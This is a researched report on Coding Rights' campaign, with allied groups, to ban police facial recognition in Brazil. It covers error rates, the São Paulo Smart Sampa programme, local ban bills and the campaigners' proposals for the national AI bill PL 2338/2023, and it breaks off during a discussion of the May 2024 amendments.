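# Coding Rights' campaign against facial recognition in Brazil's AI regulation

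## Coding Rights and the spread of police facial recognition in Brazil

Coding Rights is a Brazilian feminist organisation that works on how governments and companies build, use and regulate digital technology. Since 2021 it has campaigned for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces, especially its use by the police. Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored face images to confirm or find out who the person is. Brazil's Congress has meanwhile been working on a general law on artificial intelligence, PL 2338/2023, which would set national rules for facial recognition in public spaces. Coding Rights has campaigned alone, with three partner organisations that joined it in promoting state and municipal bans, and through Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a wider coalition of academic and civil-society groups.

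### The organisation

Joana Varon, who is based in Rio de Janeiro, founded Coding Rights in 2015, according to LACNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Latin America and the Caribbean. The activists behind it had observed that offline gender inequalities reappear online, and they wanted a critique of technology that included the experience of women and LGBT users.

Coding Rights' *Annual Report 2025* lists a core team of six, in which Varon, the founder, now shares the role of executive director with Mariana Tamari. Tamari is a journalist who came to the field through the free-software movement in 2004 and later coordinated planning and communication for election campaigns, according to her Coding Rights staff profile, *Mari Tamari*.

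Coding Rights has changed the wording of its mission over the years but kept gender at its centre. *Hacking Patriarchy Since 2015*, its report for 2021, gave its aim as exposing technologies that reinforce unequal power, with a focus on gender inequality and its intersections. The organisation's website now describes its perspective on human rights as "collective, transfeminist, decolonial, and antiracist". In practice, Coding Rights asks how a technology's harms differ by race, class, sexuality and territory as well as by gender, and that question applies fairly directly to police cameras.

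Coding Rights' current projects, as described in the 2025 report, deal mostly with data centres and their demands on water and energy, feminist approaches to AI, and speculative fiction as a way of imagining other technologies. Facial recognition does not dominate this work, and the report mentions policing only in passing, as one of several fields in which AI systems sort people.

### From camera to police stop

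Police facial recognition starts with a camera over a street, a station entrance or a festival crowd. Software finds each face and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that should be similar for two photographs of the same person and different for photographs of two people. The system then compares the template with those on a watchlist, which might include people with open arrest warrants or people whose families have reported them missing. Each comparison gives a similarity score, and the system issues an alert when a score passes a threshold the operators have set. Someone may then compare the two pictures before officers stop the person. Rebello (2026), in *Segurança pública utiliza inteligência artificial com foco em proteção de dados*, reports specialists' advice that a trained operator should check every alert before the police act on it.

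Identifying passers-by is a harder task than unlocking a phone. A glossary from the Heinrich Böll Foundation (2024) distinguishes verification from identification. In verification, a person claims an identity, for instance at a bank or a border gate, and the software makes one comparison, between their face and the one on file. In identification, the person has made no such claim, so the software must compare each passer-by with everyone on the list. Every extra name adds another chance of a false match. If a single comparison produces a false match once in 10 million times and the list holds 10,000 people, roughly one innocent passer-by in 1,000 will set off an alert, assuming that the errors are independent.

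A facial recognition system that wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 people can still produce mostly false alerts in a crowd. Suppose that 100,000 people walk past the cameras in a day, that 10 of them are wanted, and that the system finds 9 of the 10. It would also wrongly flag about 100 of the other 99,990 people, so only 9 of some 109 alerts, or roughly 8%, would be right. Officers who acted on every alert would stop about eleven innocent people for each wanted person they stopped.

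The software in this example is quite accurate, but the share of correct alerts is low because so few passers-by are wanted. With 100 wanted people in the same crowd and the same error rates, 90 alerts would be right and about 100 wrong, so nearly half would be correct. The police can also raise the threshold, but the software would then miss more wanted people. If a stricter setting cut false alerts to 1 in 10,000 but found only 7 of the original 10 wanted people, about 7 alerts in 17 would be right and three wanted people would be missed. A careful operator can also dismiss some false alerts, so the share of stops that are right may be higher than the share of alerts, by an amount that depends on the operator.

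An average error rate also doesn't show who receives the false alerts. In the first case, if the crowd consisted of two groups of equal size and the software misidentified one three times as often as the other, that group would receive 75 of the 100 false alerts. Pablo Nunes coordinates CESeC, a research centre on security and citizenship and one of Coding Rights' three partners in the campaign for local bans. In *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, a presentation to the AI committee of the Chamber of Deputies on 30 September 2025, he said that errors are more likely for Black people and for residents of poor outskirts, and that studies from 2025 still find this bias despite technical progress.

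Better software would therefore answer only part of the objection to police use. Coding Rights' *Legislators from all regions of Brazil present bills to ban facial recognition* recounts wrongful stops from the first years of police use, but it also argues that even a system without errors would bring mass surveillance to public spaces, because it treats everyone who walks by as a suspect. This second argument doesn't depend on the arithmetic above, so someone who accepts it will want a ban whatever the error rate. Someone who cares only about wrongful stops might settle for strict thresholds and human checks.

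### How far the technology has spread

Brazilian public bodies adopted facial recognition around the 2014 football World Cup and the 2016 Olympics, according to federal public defenders and CESeC researchers in O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025). In 2019, the Ministry of Justice opened federal public-security funding to these systems through Ordinance 793. *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), a national survey by CESeC and the federal public defenders' office (DPU), treats the ordinance as the measure that consolidated police use.

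The number of facial recognition projects counted in Brazil has risen quickly since. In December 2023, Brasil de Fato (2023) reported CESeC's count of about 200 projects. The 2025 survey by CESeC/DPU found 337 active projects, with 81 million people potentially under surveillance. O Jacaré reports at least 376 projects and nearly 83 million people, about 40% of the population, for April 2025. By the end of September 2025, Nunes was citing 442 projects and 87 million people to the Chamber's committee.

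All of these numbers come from CESeC, which wants a ban, so its definitions are worth checking. It has published them in *Metodologia de monitoramento*, the handbook of O Panóptico, the monitoring project it has run since 2019. The project's staff gather cases from news reports, official gazettes, transparency portals, social media and freedom-of-information requests. They exclude private premises such as shops and banks but include schools and stadiums, so not all of the 442 projects are police cameras on streets. A project counts as "active" from the tendering stage onwards, so some active projects have not yet scanned any faces.

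O Panóptico's figure of 87 million people calls for more caution because it includes every resident of each municipality where facial recognition cameras are in use or on trial in public places. O Panóptico takes the populations from the 2022 census and counts each municipality once, so a single system in São Paulo adds more than 11 million people. Nobody has counted how many of these residents have had their faces scanned, or how often.

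Evidence for 2026 comes from individual deployments rather than a new national total, and it points to further growth. Rio de Janeiro's military police will use 77 facial recognition cameras at the New Year celebrations in Copacabana, according to DOL's *Réveillon em Copacabana terá 77 câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026). The public seems largely in favour. Rebello reports that nine in ten residents of the southern state of Paraná approve of AI and video monitoring against crime. That figure covers a broad set of tools in one state, and a question about live face matching alone might draw a different answer. Still, it gives some idea of the public opposition facing a campaign for a total ban.

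Crobelatti (2026) reports in *Conselho Nacional de Direitos Humanos pede suspensão do Smart Sampa* that the National Human Rights Council asked in October for the suspension of Smart Sampa, São Paulo's municipal camera programme, after security failures let outsiders into the video system. The news site UOL had found 181 user logins and passwords exposed, along with the registration data of more than 6,000 security agents.

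Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for what police facial recognition costs in Brazil. O Jacaré cites researchers who put public investment at R$160 million (reais) or more. That can only be a minimum, since Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* gives R$600 million for Bahia alone since 2019. Smart Sampa costs about R$10 million a month, and Nunes cites a study that found no significant effect on crime in the city.

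### The gap in data protection law

Brazil's 2018 general data protection law, the LGPD, classes biometric data as sensitive. But article 4 exempts processing that serves only public security, national defence, state security or the investigation and prosecution of crimes, and leaves these fields to a separate law. In 2025 CESeC/DPU still found no regulatory framework for police facial recognition.

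Article 4 sets conditions on the exemption. The separate law may provide only for measures that are proportionate and strictly necessary to the public interest, and it must respect due process, the rights of the people whose data the state handles, and the LGPD's general principles. Those principles include a specific purpose, use of only the data needed for it, transparency, security, non-discrimination and accountability. Article 4 also restricts the role of private companies and requires the data protection authority, the ANPD, to issue technical opinions or recommendations on exempt processing and to request impact reports from those responsible.

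On paper, data protection law partly covers police cameras. But most of these conditions describe what a future law must contain, and a power to recommend is much weaker than a power to forbid. CESeC/DPU report a lack of ANPD supervision, breaches of the LGPD and private companies operating without control. Transparência Brasil, which monitors public spending and government openness, similarly objects that companies with interests of their own hold the population's biometric data, which it considers to be in conflict with the LGPD.

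When the LGPD applies in full, the ANPD can order an institution to stop using facial recognition. SC Media's *Brazil’s data authority orders halt to facial recognition in Paraná schools* (2026) reports one such case outside policing. In August 2026, the ANPD ordered Paraná's state schools to immediately stop using facial recognition to take attendance. The pilot covered about a million students in 2,136 institutions. The ANPD found that the state's education department had not shown an adequate legal basis or sufficient guarantees of security. It also judged the collection unnecessary and disproportionate because there are less invasive ways to take attendance. Using street cameras to search for fugitives raises the same questions of necessity and proportionality, but the public-security exemption is an obstacle to a similar order.

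Two bills before Congress could narrow the gap. One is the general AI bill. The other, PL 1828/2023, deals specifically with facial recognition and would set general rules for its use by public bodies and operators of essential public services. It reached the agenda of the full Chamber in July 2026, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial*. The text proposed by the rapporteur, the deputy who reports on the bill, would permit the cameras in stations, trains, streets and public buildings, but would require human intervention and data security and prohibit mass surveillance.

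### The AI bill's path through Congress

PL 2338/2023 sorts AI systems by risk. It prohibits "excessive risk" uses, some with exceptions, and permits "high risk" uses subject to duties such as impact assessment and human oversight. Police identification of passers-by has been disputed at each stage of the bill.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The Senate sets up an expert commission of jurists (CJSUBIA), which drafts the text. |
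| May 2023 | Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco introduces the draft as PL 2338/2023. |
| 2024 | A temporary Senate committee on AI (CTIA) rewrites the bill. |
| 10 December 2024 | The Senate passes the bill, which then goes to the Chamber of Deputies. |
| 2025 | A committee of the Chamber holds hearings, among them the September session with Nunes. |
| June 2026 | The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, puts off the floor vote. |

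*Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that Motta said the vote was delayed because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report, other business was blocking the Chamber's agenda, and talks with the Senate were still going on. The Senate's view matters because any change the deputies make sends the bill back there. In late August, with the election campaign under way, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described Ribeiro as the bill's rapporteur.

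## The campaign for state and municipal bans

Before Coding Rights asked legislators to ban facial recognition in public spaces, it studied how federal bodies used the technology to check people's identities. *Reconhecimento facial no setor público e identidades trans* (Silva and Varon, 2021) examined how these checks could affect trans people, whose names, photographs and recorded sex may not match one another in official databases.

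### The 2021 study of trans people and public services

Mariah Rafaela Silva and Joana Varon circulated an online questionnaire among trans activists, interviewed five activists and researchers, and sent freedom-of-information requests to federal bodies. Only 22 people answered the questionnaire, and Silva and Varon warn that the answers have no statistical value. Of the 21 who answered the questions about risk, 19 thought facial recognition could work in a transphobic way, and 18 expected it to make them more likely to be stopped in public places. The questionnaire did not measure how often the systems fail.

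The federal bodies' replies come closer to answering that question, but they mostly show how little anyone had measured. The social security institute, INSS, was testing face matching as "proof of life", the check that a pensioner is still alive. In a first trial in 2019, the software validated only 64.32% of attempts. In later figures from INSS, 70.89% of people who opened the service completed the check, 24.57% did not do the face scan and 4.53% failed. About 6% of those who did the scan therefore failed. That is a much lower rate than in the first trial, but in a pilot with some 300,000 pensioners it could still mean thousands of people.

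Serpro, the state company that matches faces against driving-licence photographs, replied that it could not compile false-positive statistics because doing so would require monitoring its clients' data. It said its algorithms had reached 99.9% accuracy but did not explain how it had tested them. The federal tax authority, which used facial recognition for customs checks at 15 international airports, had no false-positive statistics either and cited acceptance tests from the original purchase. None of these bodies supplied error rates by race or gender identity.

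Software that checks a claimed identity typically harms people by failing to recognise them. Silva and Varon give the example of a Black trans student in the Federal District who lost her bus pass this way and remained without it after she appealed. Police cameras cause harm through the opposite error, mistaking one person for another. The INSS failure rate is therefore poor evidence about street cameras, although the lack of monitoring is a concern for both uses.

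Silva and Varon concluded that federal bodies had adopted face matching with little transparency about its errors, and that the technology tends to reinforce fixed ideas of what men and women look like. They recommended more transparency, oversight by civil society, and courts willing to punish police forces and states when false matches harm innocent people. They did not recommend a ban, and even thought that trans people might use the technology for their own purposes. Eleven months later, Coding Rights was promoting a ban on a different use of the technology.

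### #SaiDaMinhaCara and its bills

The initiative #SaiDaMinhaCara ("Get out of my face") brought together Coding Rights, the consumer institute IDEC, CESeC, and MediaLab at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, which took part with the surveillance-research network Lavits. Nunes told Brasil de Fato (2022) that the organisations wrote a model bill for states and municipalities and then contacted legislators across the country to see who would file it. They focused on public spaces because they thought the most rights violations could occur there.

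Dani Monteiro filed the first bill in Rio de Janeiro's state assembly on 8 December 2021, and Reimont filed one in the city council the same day. On 21 June 2022, more than 50 legislators followed with a joint filing that covered 12 states and the Federal District. Most were state or city legislators, but one federal deputy, Benedita da Silva, also took part. Coding Rights pointed to precedents abroad, including San Francisco's 2019 ban on the use of facial recognition by police and other city agencies, and saw a cross-party consensus in the filing. "Consensus" is probably too strong, since the five sponsors whose parties Coding Rights and Brasil de Fato name all belonged to the left-wing parties PSOL, PT or PCdoB.

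In São Paulo, three state deputies filed the text as PL 385/2022. Its key clause forbids public authorities to "obtain, acquire, retain, sell, possess, receive, request, access, develop, improve or use" facial recognition technologies or information derived from them, or to hire others to do so. Under this wording, a police force could not, for instance, avoid the ban by asking a private company for its matches. As quoted, the clause has no exception for serious crimes or missing people. Read on its own, it would also cover identity checks at a state agency's counter, which is broader than the focus on public spaces that Nunes described.

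Calling for a ban was a change of direction for Brazilian civil society. In *The Problem of Automated Facial Recognition Technologies in Brazil*, Souza and Zanatta (2021) noted that open letters from Coalizão Direitos na Rede in 2019 and 2020 had raised concerns about facial recognition without directly demanding a ban. Souza, then a lawyer at IDEC, and Zanatta thought such a demand might develop but expected two obstacles: the constant talk of a public-security crisis, and Brazil's federal structure, which concentrates power over privacy law at the national level and so makes the legality of local bans uncertain.

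The bills have not kept facial recognition out of São Paulo and Rio, the two cities whose councils supplied the most supporters. São Paulo launched Smart Sampa in 2024, and Rio's military police are preparing to scan this year's New Year crowds. Opponents have also gone to court, with mixed results. By June 2022 a court had halted the installation of facial recognition on three São Paulo metro lines. A judge later suspended the tender for Smart Sampa over data protection and fundamental rights, but the city soon won permission to proceed and rescheduled the auction for 26 May 2023, according to Agência Brasil's *São Paulo to have facial recognition cameras* (2023).

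The campaigners may also have had trouble reaching the people they most wanted to protect. *Para quais rostos as câmeras apontam?*, a study of three initiatives, including #SaiDaMinhaCara and the national campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira, draws on documents and interviews with members. It finds that the three shared strategies and talked to one another, but worked mainly online. Many residents with little online presence are among the main targets of street surveillance.

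### Two arguments for a ban

Coding Rights and its partners object to facial recognition's biased errors, which they say affect Black people, women and trans people, and to its use for mass surveillance. Souza and Zanatta call these the arguments from "endemic bias" and "endemic oppression". They take the oppression argument from a 2018 essay by philosopher Evan Selinger and law professor Woodrow Hartzog, who think facial recognition is too dangerous for ordinary regulation to contain.

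Someone who objects only to biased errors has reason to suspend facial recognition until engineers fix them, and then to allow it. Better accuracy does not address the argument that the technology is oppressive, because the software still scans everyone. On that argument, better accuracy could even make matters worse by making it easier to follow a person around a city.

São Paulo's security secretary, Orlando Morando, demonstrated that power to the news agency AFP, whose report appeared in Malay Mail (2026). He uploaded a photograph of himself, and within seconds the system displayed images of him in various places around the city. Unless operators had set the system to look for him beforehand, this is hard to reconcile with the assurance in Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Segundo Relatório de Transparência* that Smart Sampa stores no personal information except images linked to wanted or missing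 people.

There is also some evidence that Smart Sampa, promoted as a defence against violent crime, serves other purposes. The system led officers to arrest 1,198 people on warrants between May and November 2025. The city lists 595 of them under "other" offences, which it says include unpaid child support, traffic offences and illegal weapons. Amarilis Costa, who directs a lawyers' network and co-wrote a critical report on the programme, told AFP that nearly all the arrests in this category concern child support, and called the result "civil control". The arrests were not necessarily improper, since the police were carrying out court orders, but they weaken the claim that scanning everyone is a proportionate response to serious crime.

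The weight the oppression argument deserves depends partly on values. A defender of the cameras could propose deleting the data of everyone who does not match and requiring a judge's permission for each search. Selinger and Hartzog reply that even under strict rules, people behave differently when they suspect that someone is watching. But one retiree told AFP that Smart Sampa reminded her of *1984* and that she approved "100 per cent".

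### Wrongful stops and who suffers them

The first Brazilian deployments produced clear mistakes. On the second day of a trial in Rio, police arrested a woman whom the system had confused with someone already in prison. After a false match, the authorities moved a man from Piauí to the Federal District and held him for three days. In Salvador, officers stopped a 25-year-old with special needs whom they mistook for a robbery suspect. Nunes also cites a police report showing that 63% of the people detained during one day of camera use around Rio's Maracanã stadium had no warrant against them.

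Smart Sampa's record is much better than that, at least by the city's own count. Officers made 1,334 stops after alerts in the six months to November 2025, and about 90% of these ended in an arrest on a valid warrant. They released seven people on the spot and took another 129 to a police station before letting them go:

| Reason for release at the station | People |
|---|---|
| Warrant no longer valid | 88 |
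| False facial match | 36 |
| Errors in the records | 5 |

False matches at the station therefore made up less than 3% of stops. An operator checks each alert before officers act, which helps explain why most stops were right even though searching large crowds can produce mostly false alerts. The city says it arrested nobody because of a facial recognition error, which is true only if "arrest" means a formal arrest at the station, since officers had already taken the 36 people there. In December 2025, an 80-year-old retiree spent hours in custody because the system had confused him with a rapist.

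Errors may also be increasing as the programme grows. From the city's reports, AFP counted at least 59 cases of mistaken identity in Smart Sampa's first year, which implies about 23 in the first six months and 36 in the next six. The number rose even though the city had raised the required similarity score from 90% to 92%. The city plausibly attributes the rise to more cameras producing more alerts and to its list of wanted people, which had grown from about 80,000 faces to 172,000, and a stricter threshold can't be relied on to offset a much longer list.

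Lapsed warrants caused more than twice as many releases as false matches, and more accurate face matching would not prevent those arrests. The city blames the courts for failing to update the national warrant database, but the cause makes little difference to the person arrested. In November 2025, for example, armed officers burst into a therapy session at a mental health centre and took away a patient whose warrant was no longer valid.

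It is impossible to tell from the official data whether these errors fall more heavily on Black people in São Paulo. The city has no recorded colour for 27 of the 36 people it misidentified. Of the other nine, four were white and five were Black (*preta* or *parda*, the two colour categories that Brazilian statistics usually combine). Black people also made up 58% of those arrested whose colour was recorded, but nine misidentifications are far too few for a comparison. Morando told AFP that the system has "no prejudice", and the city blames the justice system for the missing data.

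Evidence from elsewhere gives better grounds for concern. Silva and Varon cite a 2019 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology of 189 algorithms from 99 developers. In searches that compare one face against many, as police cameras do, false positives were most common for Black women. Software has changed since then, and Nunes did not name the 2025 studies he relied on in the slides he showed the Chamber. It is therefore uncertain how large the gap in error rates is in the systems Brazilian police now use.

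Another widely quoted figure comes from a monitoring network, which found that 90% of 151 people arrested through facial recognition in four states in 2019 were Black. This figure counts correct and mistaken arrests together, so it doesn't measure error. It may reflect where the police put cameras and whom the courts want arrested. Nunes makes a related point about Copacabana and Rio's favelas, where he thinks racism shapes the choice of locations. Equal error rates would not correct that, so better software can't fully answer the bias argument.

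### Smart Sampa and crime

Supporters of the cameras can accept some mistakes if the system makes the city safer. Bruno Pantaleão and Nunes tested whether it does in a 2025 study for CESeC. Breno de Carvalho Monteiro describes their work in a paper in Pinto, Guerra and colleagues' *Internet* (2025), a volume of conference papers. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a place that adopts a policy with the change over the same period in places that do not. For example, if robberies fell by 15% in the capital and by 12% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the cameras would be a fall of three percentage points.

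The study compared police districts in the capital with a control group of districts in São Paulo state's other municipalities. Using data from February 2024 to July 2025, it found no statistically significant effect on thefts, robberies, homicides, arrests of people caught in the act or arrests on warrants. Since cameras in the capital might also affect crime in neighbouring municipalities, Pantaleão and Nunes repeated the analysis without those municipalities, and the result did not change.

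This finding does not prove that the cameras do nothing. Monteiro reports no effect sizes or margins of error, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. The method also assumes that crime in the capital would otherwise have followed the same trend as in the rest of the state, which is a strong assumption for a city of 12 million people. The camera network nearly doubled between November 2024 and September 2025 and reached its full 40,000 cameras only after the study period had ended. In addition, CESeC had already campaigned for a ban.

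The city counters that robberies fell nearly 15% in 2025. Without a comparison group, the cameras' effect can't be separated from a wider decline, so the CESeC study is still the better evidence on crime. The city has a stronger case on individual arrests. By March 2026 it credited Smart Sampa with catching 3,000 fugitives and nearly 4,000 people in the act of committing a crime. The warrant arrests from May to November 2025 included 113 people wanted for robbery, 38 for homicide and 28 for rape. Some of them might have escaped arrest without the cameras, even if capturing them did not measurably change the crime rate.

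Smart Sampa also located 63 missing people in those six months, up from 39 in the previous six. Of these, 23 returned to their families. The other 40 went to a police station, where officers close the case if the person is well and does not want to go home. The clause quoted from PL 385/2022 would also forbid these searches.

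## What Coding Rights and its allies asked of the Senate

On 30 June 2022, nine days after the joint filing of the local bills, Coding Rights (2022) contributed to a public consultation opened by the Senate's commission of jurists. PL 2338/2023 did not yet exist, and the commission was working from three older AI bills. Coding Rights submitted a critique of AI in public services, a detailed case and, as an example of good regulation, the local bans it had just helped to launch, but it proposed no draft articles.

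### Coding Rights' testimony and submission

Coding Rights had already taken part in a hearing on 12 May. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 4ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Bianca Kremer represented Coding Rights and the institute IDP on a panel about transparency, human review and the correction of bias. Those topics concern systems that someone has already decided to use. In the written submission, which Kremer co-signed, Coding Rights wanted governments to ask first whether they needed an AI system at all, who had requested it, who would benefit and whom it would harm.

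Coding Rights also wanted to reverse the burden of proof. It argued that a system is very probably causing harm until someone shows that it isn't, especially if it targets marginalised communities. Taken literally, this standard would block almost every system, since nobody can prove that a system does no harm at all. A more workable version would require public bodies to assess the risks before they deploy a system.

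For judging such systems, Joana Varon and Paz Peña, a consultant to Coding Rights, had devised a framework of eight harms:

| Harm | What Coding Rights means by it |
|---|---|
| Surveillance of the poor | Authorities turn poverty into data and use it to profile and punish people. |
| Structural racism | Software reproduces racial inequality while appearing objective. |
| Patriarchy by design | Systems sort people into two genders and reinforce stereotypes. |
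| Digital colonialism | Companies treat personal data as a free raw material. |
| Social and environmental damage | AI consumes energy and minerals, some of them from disputed land. |
| Automated neoliberal policy | Governments use software to cut welfare and decide who counts as poor. |
| Precarious work | Badly paid workers label images and clean data. |
| Lack of transparency | Public bodies adopt tools without outside supervision. |

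At least four of these harms bear directly on police cameras: surveillance of the poor, racism, gender and transparency. But the framework has no threshold for how serious a harm must be before the law should prohibit a system instead of regulating it.

Coding Rights backed its critique with freedom-of-information requests to 45 federal bodies. By October 2021, 23 of them had replied that they used some kind of AI, if only in a pilot. Coding Rights called this a majority, though it was a bare one. It added that little or nothing was known about whether anyone had assessed the systems' necessity, efficiency or risks. The replies can't show whether such assessments were made, because the requests covered only the names and purposes of the projects. The requests also covered AI of every kind, so the 23 bodies don't necessarily use facial recognition.

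The submission details one case, Horus, a system for predicting teenage pregnancy. Microsoft and the Argentine province of Salta began testing it in 2015 with data on more than 12,000 girls and women aged 10 to 19. The data included their ethnicity, neighbourhood, disabilities and whether they had hot water at home. The developers promised to predict, with 86% accuracy, which girls would become pregnant five or six years later.

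An accuracy figure of 86% can mean very little, because if 14 in 100 girls in the data became pregnant, a program that predicted no pregnancy for anyone would be right just as often. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires examined Microsoft's method and found inflated results, gross statistical errors and biased data.

Horus came to Brazil in 2019, with Campina Grande in Paraíba as the first test city. In reply to questions from Coding Rights, the Ministry of Citizenship said that it had paid Microsoft nothing and that the data came from three social-assistance databases. The system could therefore single out only girls from families already on those registers. The ministry had no information on margins of error and said it could not supply statistics on effectiveness because the project was a six-month pilot. Coding Rights concluded that only Microsoft had gained from the results.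 The ministry's reply does not establish that, but it does show that a public body had tested software on poor children without being able to report how well it worked.

Coding Rights judged that Horus displayed all eight harms. It had picked Horus as an especially clear example, so the case illustrates the framework but does not show how common such projects are.

The last part of the submission presents the #SaiDaMinhaCara bills as a model of "protective regulation". Most of it reproduces the statement that Coding Rights and its three partners wrote for the joint filing, though it dates Reimont's bill in Rio's city council to 27 September 2021, not 8 December. It also adds to the San Francisco precedent, citing Boston and Cambridge, which restricted police use in 2020, and a 2021 vote in the European Parliament. Coding Rights used these cases to argue that legislators can refuse a new technology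 and need not treat its spread as inevitable.

Coding Rights hoped the jurists would take its considerations into account and offered to advise them on specific wording, but it did not explicitly ask them to put a ban into the federal law. That demand reached the Senate in an open letter that Coding Rights had signed with many other organisations.

### The coalition and the national campaign

Coalizão Direitos na Rede has 51 member organisations, according to CIVICUS's *Brazilian Civil Society’s Long Fight for Human Rights in AI Governance*, which makes it much larger than the group behind the local bills. It has worked on AI regulation since 2020, according to its own *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025). It opposed PL 21/2020, one of the three older bills, which industry favoured and which would have regulated AI lightly. According to CIVICUS, pressure from the coalition and other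 groups led the Senate to hold hearings on an alternative.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) first sought a say in the process. In a letter of 23 February 2022, six days after the jurists' commission began work, the coalition asked for public hearings with the groups that AI affects and for thematic groups with specialists from other fields. Civil-society organisations also objected that the commission had no Black or Indigenous jurists. The wider range of speakers at the hearings partly solved this problem, according to Ação Educativa's *A importancia da Participacao Social na Regulacao da Inteligencia Artificial no Brasil* (2024).

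Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get my face out of your sights") is the national campaign for a total ban on facial recognition in public security. Its demands are in Coalizão Direitos na Rede's open letter of 8 March 2022, *Carta Aberta pelo Banimento Total do Uso das Tecnologias Digitais de Reconhecimento*. The coalition's secretariat emailed the letter to the jurists on 20 June, the day before the joint filing of the local bills, and the Senate's mail system marked the email as possible spam.

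Coding Rights signed the letter in its own name, as did its partners IDEC, CESeC, MediaLab and Lavits, so all the organisations behind #SaiDaMinhaCara also supported the national campaign. The coalition signed separately, but this doesn't settle whether Coding Rights belongs to it, because the individual signatories included both Ação Educativa, a coalition member, and foreign groups such as India's Internet Freedom Foundation. Coding Rights' signature is good evidence that it backed the campaign's 2022 demands, but weaker evidence that it approved everything the coalition requested later.

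The signatories made five demands:

- Governments at every level should prohibit facial recognition in public security, including systems they hire from companies.
- They should stop existing projects and help people whose rights these had violated to seek redress.
- They should publish impact reports covering costs, stops, arrests and error rates.
- Companies should refuse to supply the technology for policing, and banks and development agencies should refuse to fund it.
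- Public defenders, prosecutors and the data protection authority should work for a ban, if necessary in court.

A federal prohibition would also have made Souza and Zanatta's doubt about the legality of local bans less important.

The signatories wanted a ban "and not just a moratorium", which would suspend the technology only until its users met certain conditions. They argued that no technical or legal safeguard could remove the threat of constant surveillance, which would mean that no condition could justify ending a suspension. Jamila Venturini of the Latin American organisation Derechos Digitales had raised the option of a moratorium at the May hearing, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022). She told the jurists that the UN human rights chief, Michelle Bachelet, supported one on facial recognition. Derechos Digitales nevertheless signed the letter.

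The campaign's other material leaves more room for a moratorium. Horrara Moreira wrote its guide for lawyers, *Miniguia para juristas sobre o uso de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial*, after a workshop with Rio's public defenders, and the coalition published it in December 2022. Moreira (2022) reports that only 3.6% of 903 alerts in Bahia in 2019 led to arrest warrants. She also gives the numbers behind the 63% error rate at the Maracanã stadium, which comes from a very small sample: 7 mistakes among 11 people detained. She concludes that the technology "in its current state of development" isn't worth its cost. An opponent could accept this and reply that Smart Sampa has since done much better, but that wouldn't answer the open letter's argument about constant surveillance.

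In May 2024 the US privacy organisation EPIC (2024) gave the campaign an international award, citing its open letters, educational work and direct contact with police and legislators.

The coalition made its own submission to the jurists on 30 June 2022, about twelve hours before Coding Rights. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) was more specific than Coding Rights about what the law should contain. It proposed banning facial recognition in public spaces, predictive policing, autonomous weapons, emotion recognition and social scoring, and letting the future regulator ban other uses. It argued against facial recognition mainly on the grounds of racial discrimination and low accuracy, so its case was more vulnerable than the open letter's to the reply that better software would solve the problem.

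### The technical note of August 2023

The jurists delivered their draft in December 2022 without the ban. After the draft became PL 2338/2023, the coalition published a letter of support for the bill in June 2023 and then a long technical note on how to improve it. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), researchers at LAPIN, an internet policy laboratory, wrote the note and proposed adding to the bill's prohibited uses "biometric identification systems for public security activities, whether in real time or in retrospect".

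The last words matter because police can match faces as people pass a camera, or record the street and search the footage days later. If the law prohibited only live matching, officers could still reconstruct where someone had been. The LAPIN wording would have covered both. But it mentions neither faces nor public spaces, so, read literally, it might also have stopped the police from using AI to match fingerprints from a crime scene, which would be much broader than anything in the open letter.

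Azevedo and colleagues also objected to the bill classifying criminal investigation as high risk. The bill permits high-risk uses, so this classification would allow uses they thought the law should forbid. They wanted the bill to prohibit software that estimates a person's risk of offending and AI that searches large datasets for crime patterns.

Their most technical objection concerned article 15, which would have let police identify passers-by in some cases, including a crime in progress, if a specific federal law provided for it and a judge had given permission. The constitution lets police arrest someone caught in the act without a judge's order, so the researchers concluded that the article would be unconstitutional from the outset. This seems to confuse arrest with surveillance, since a surveillance system may need a warrant even when an arrest doesn't. Their practical point is stronger,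 because a judge can hardly give permission in advance for a search prompted by a crime that has only just begun.

### The amendments of May 2024

In April 2024 the rapporteur of the Senate AI committee (CTIA), Eduardo Gomes, released a preliminary rewrite of the bill. It met one request from the LAPIN note by prohibiting software that estimates the risk that someone will commit a crime, but the campaigners thought it was worse than the original on facial recognition. On 9 May, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira sent Gomes proposed amendments, together with a criminal-justice network, an institute of criminal law, a research group at the federal public defenders' school and the organisation Complexos. Coding Rights did not sign by name.

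| Gomes's draft | Requested change |
|---|---|
| Article 13 prohibits the implementation and use of certain AI systems. | Prohibit their development, distribution and application as well. |
| Article 13 prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities to induce harmful behaviour. | Also cover systems that restrict freedom or autonomy, or children's development and mental health. |
| Article 13 prohibits some autonomous weapons. | Prohibit all of them and leave detailed rules to a separate law. |
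| Article 14 prohibits live biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with four exceptions. | Delete every exception. |
| Article 15 leaves the regulatory system to decide which AI uses are high risk, using set criteria. | Name ten high-risk uses in the law and let regulators add others. |
| Article 15 includes biometric identification among the criteria for high risk. | Delete that criterion. |

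The signatories extended article 13 to development and distribution because they saw no sense in letting companies build and sell systems too dangerous to use. But live facial recognition was in article 14, which prohibited only its use, so the amendments as worded would have let a Brazilian company keep developing it and selling it abroad. The open letter had at least asked companies not to supply the technology to the police.

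For the change on vulnerabilities, the signatories cited facial recognition in schools, including a system in Paraná that monitored pupils' emotions.

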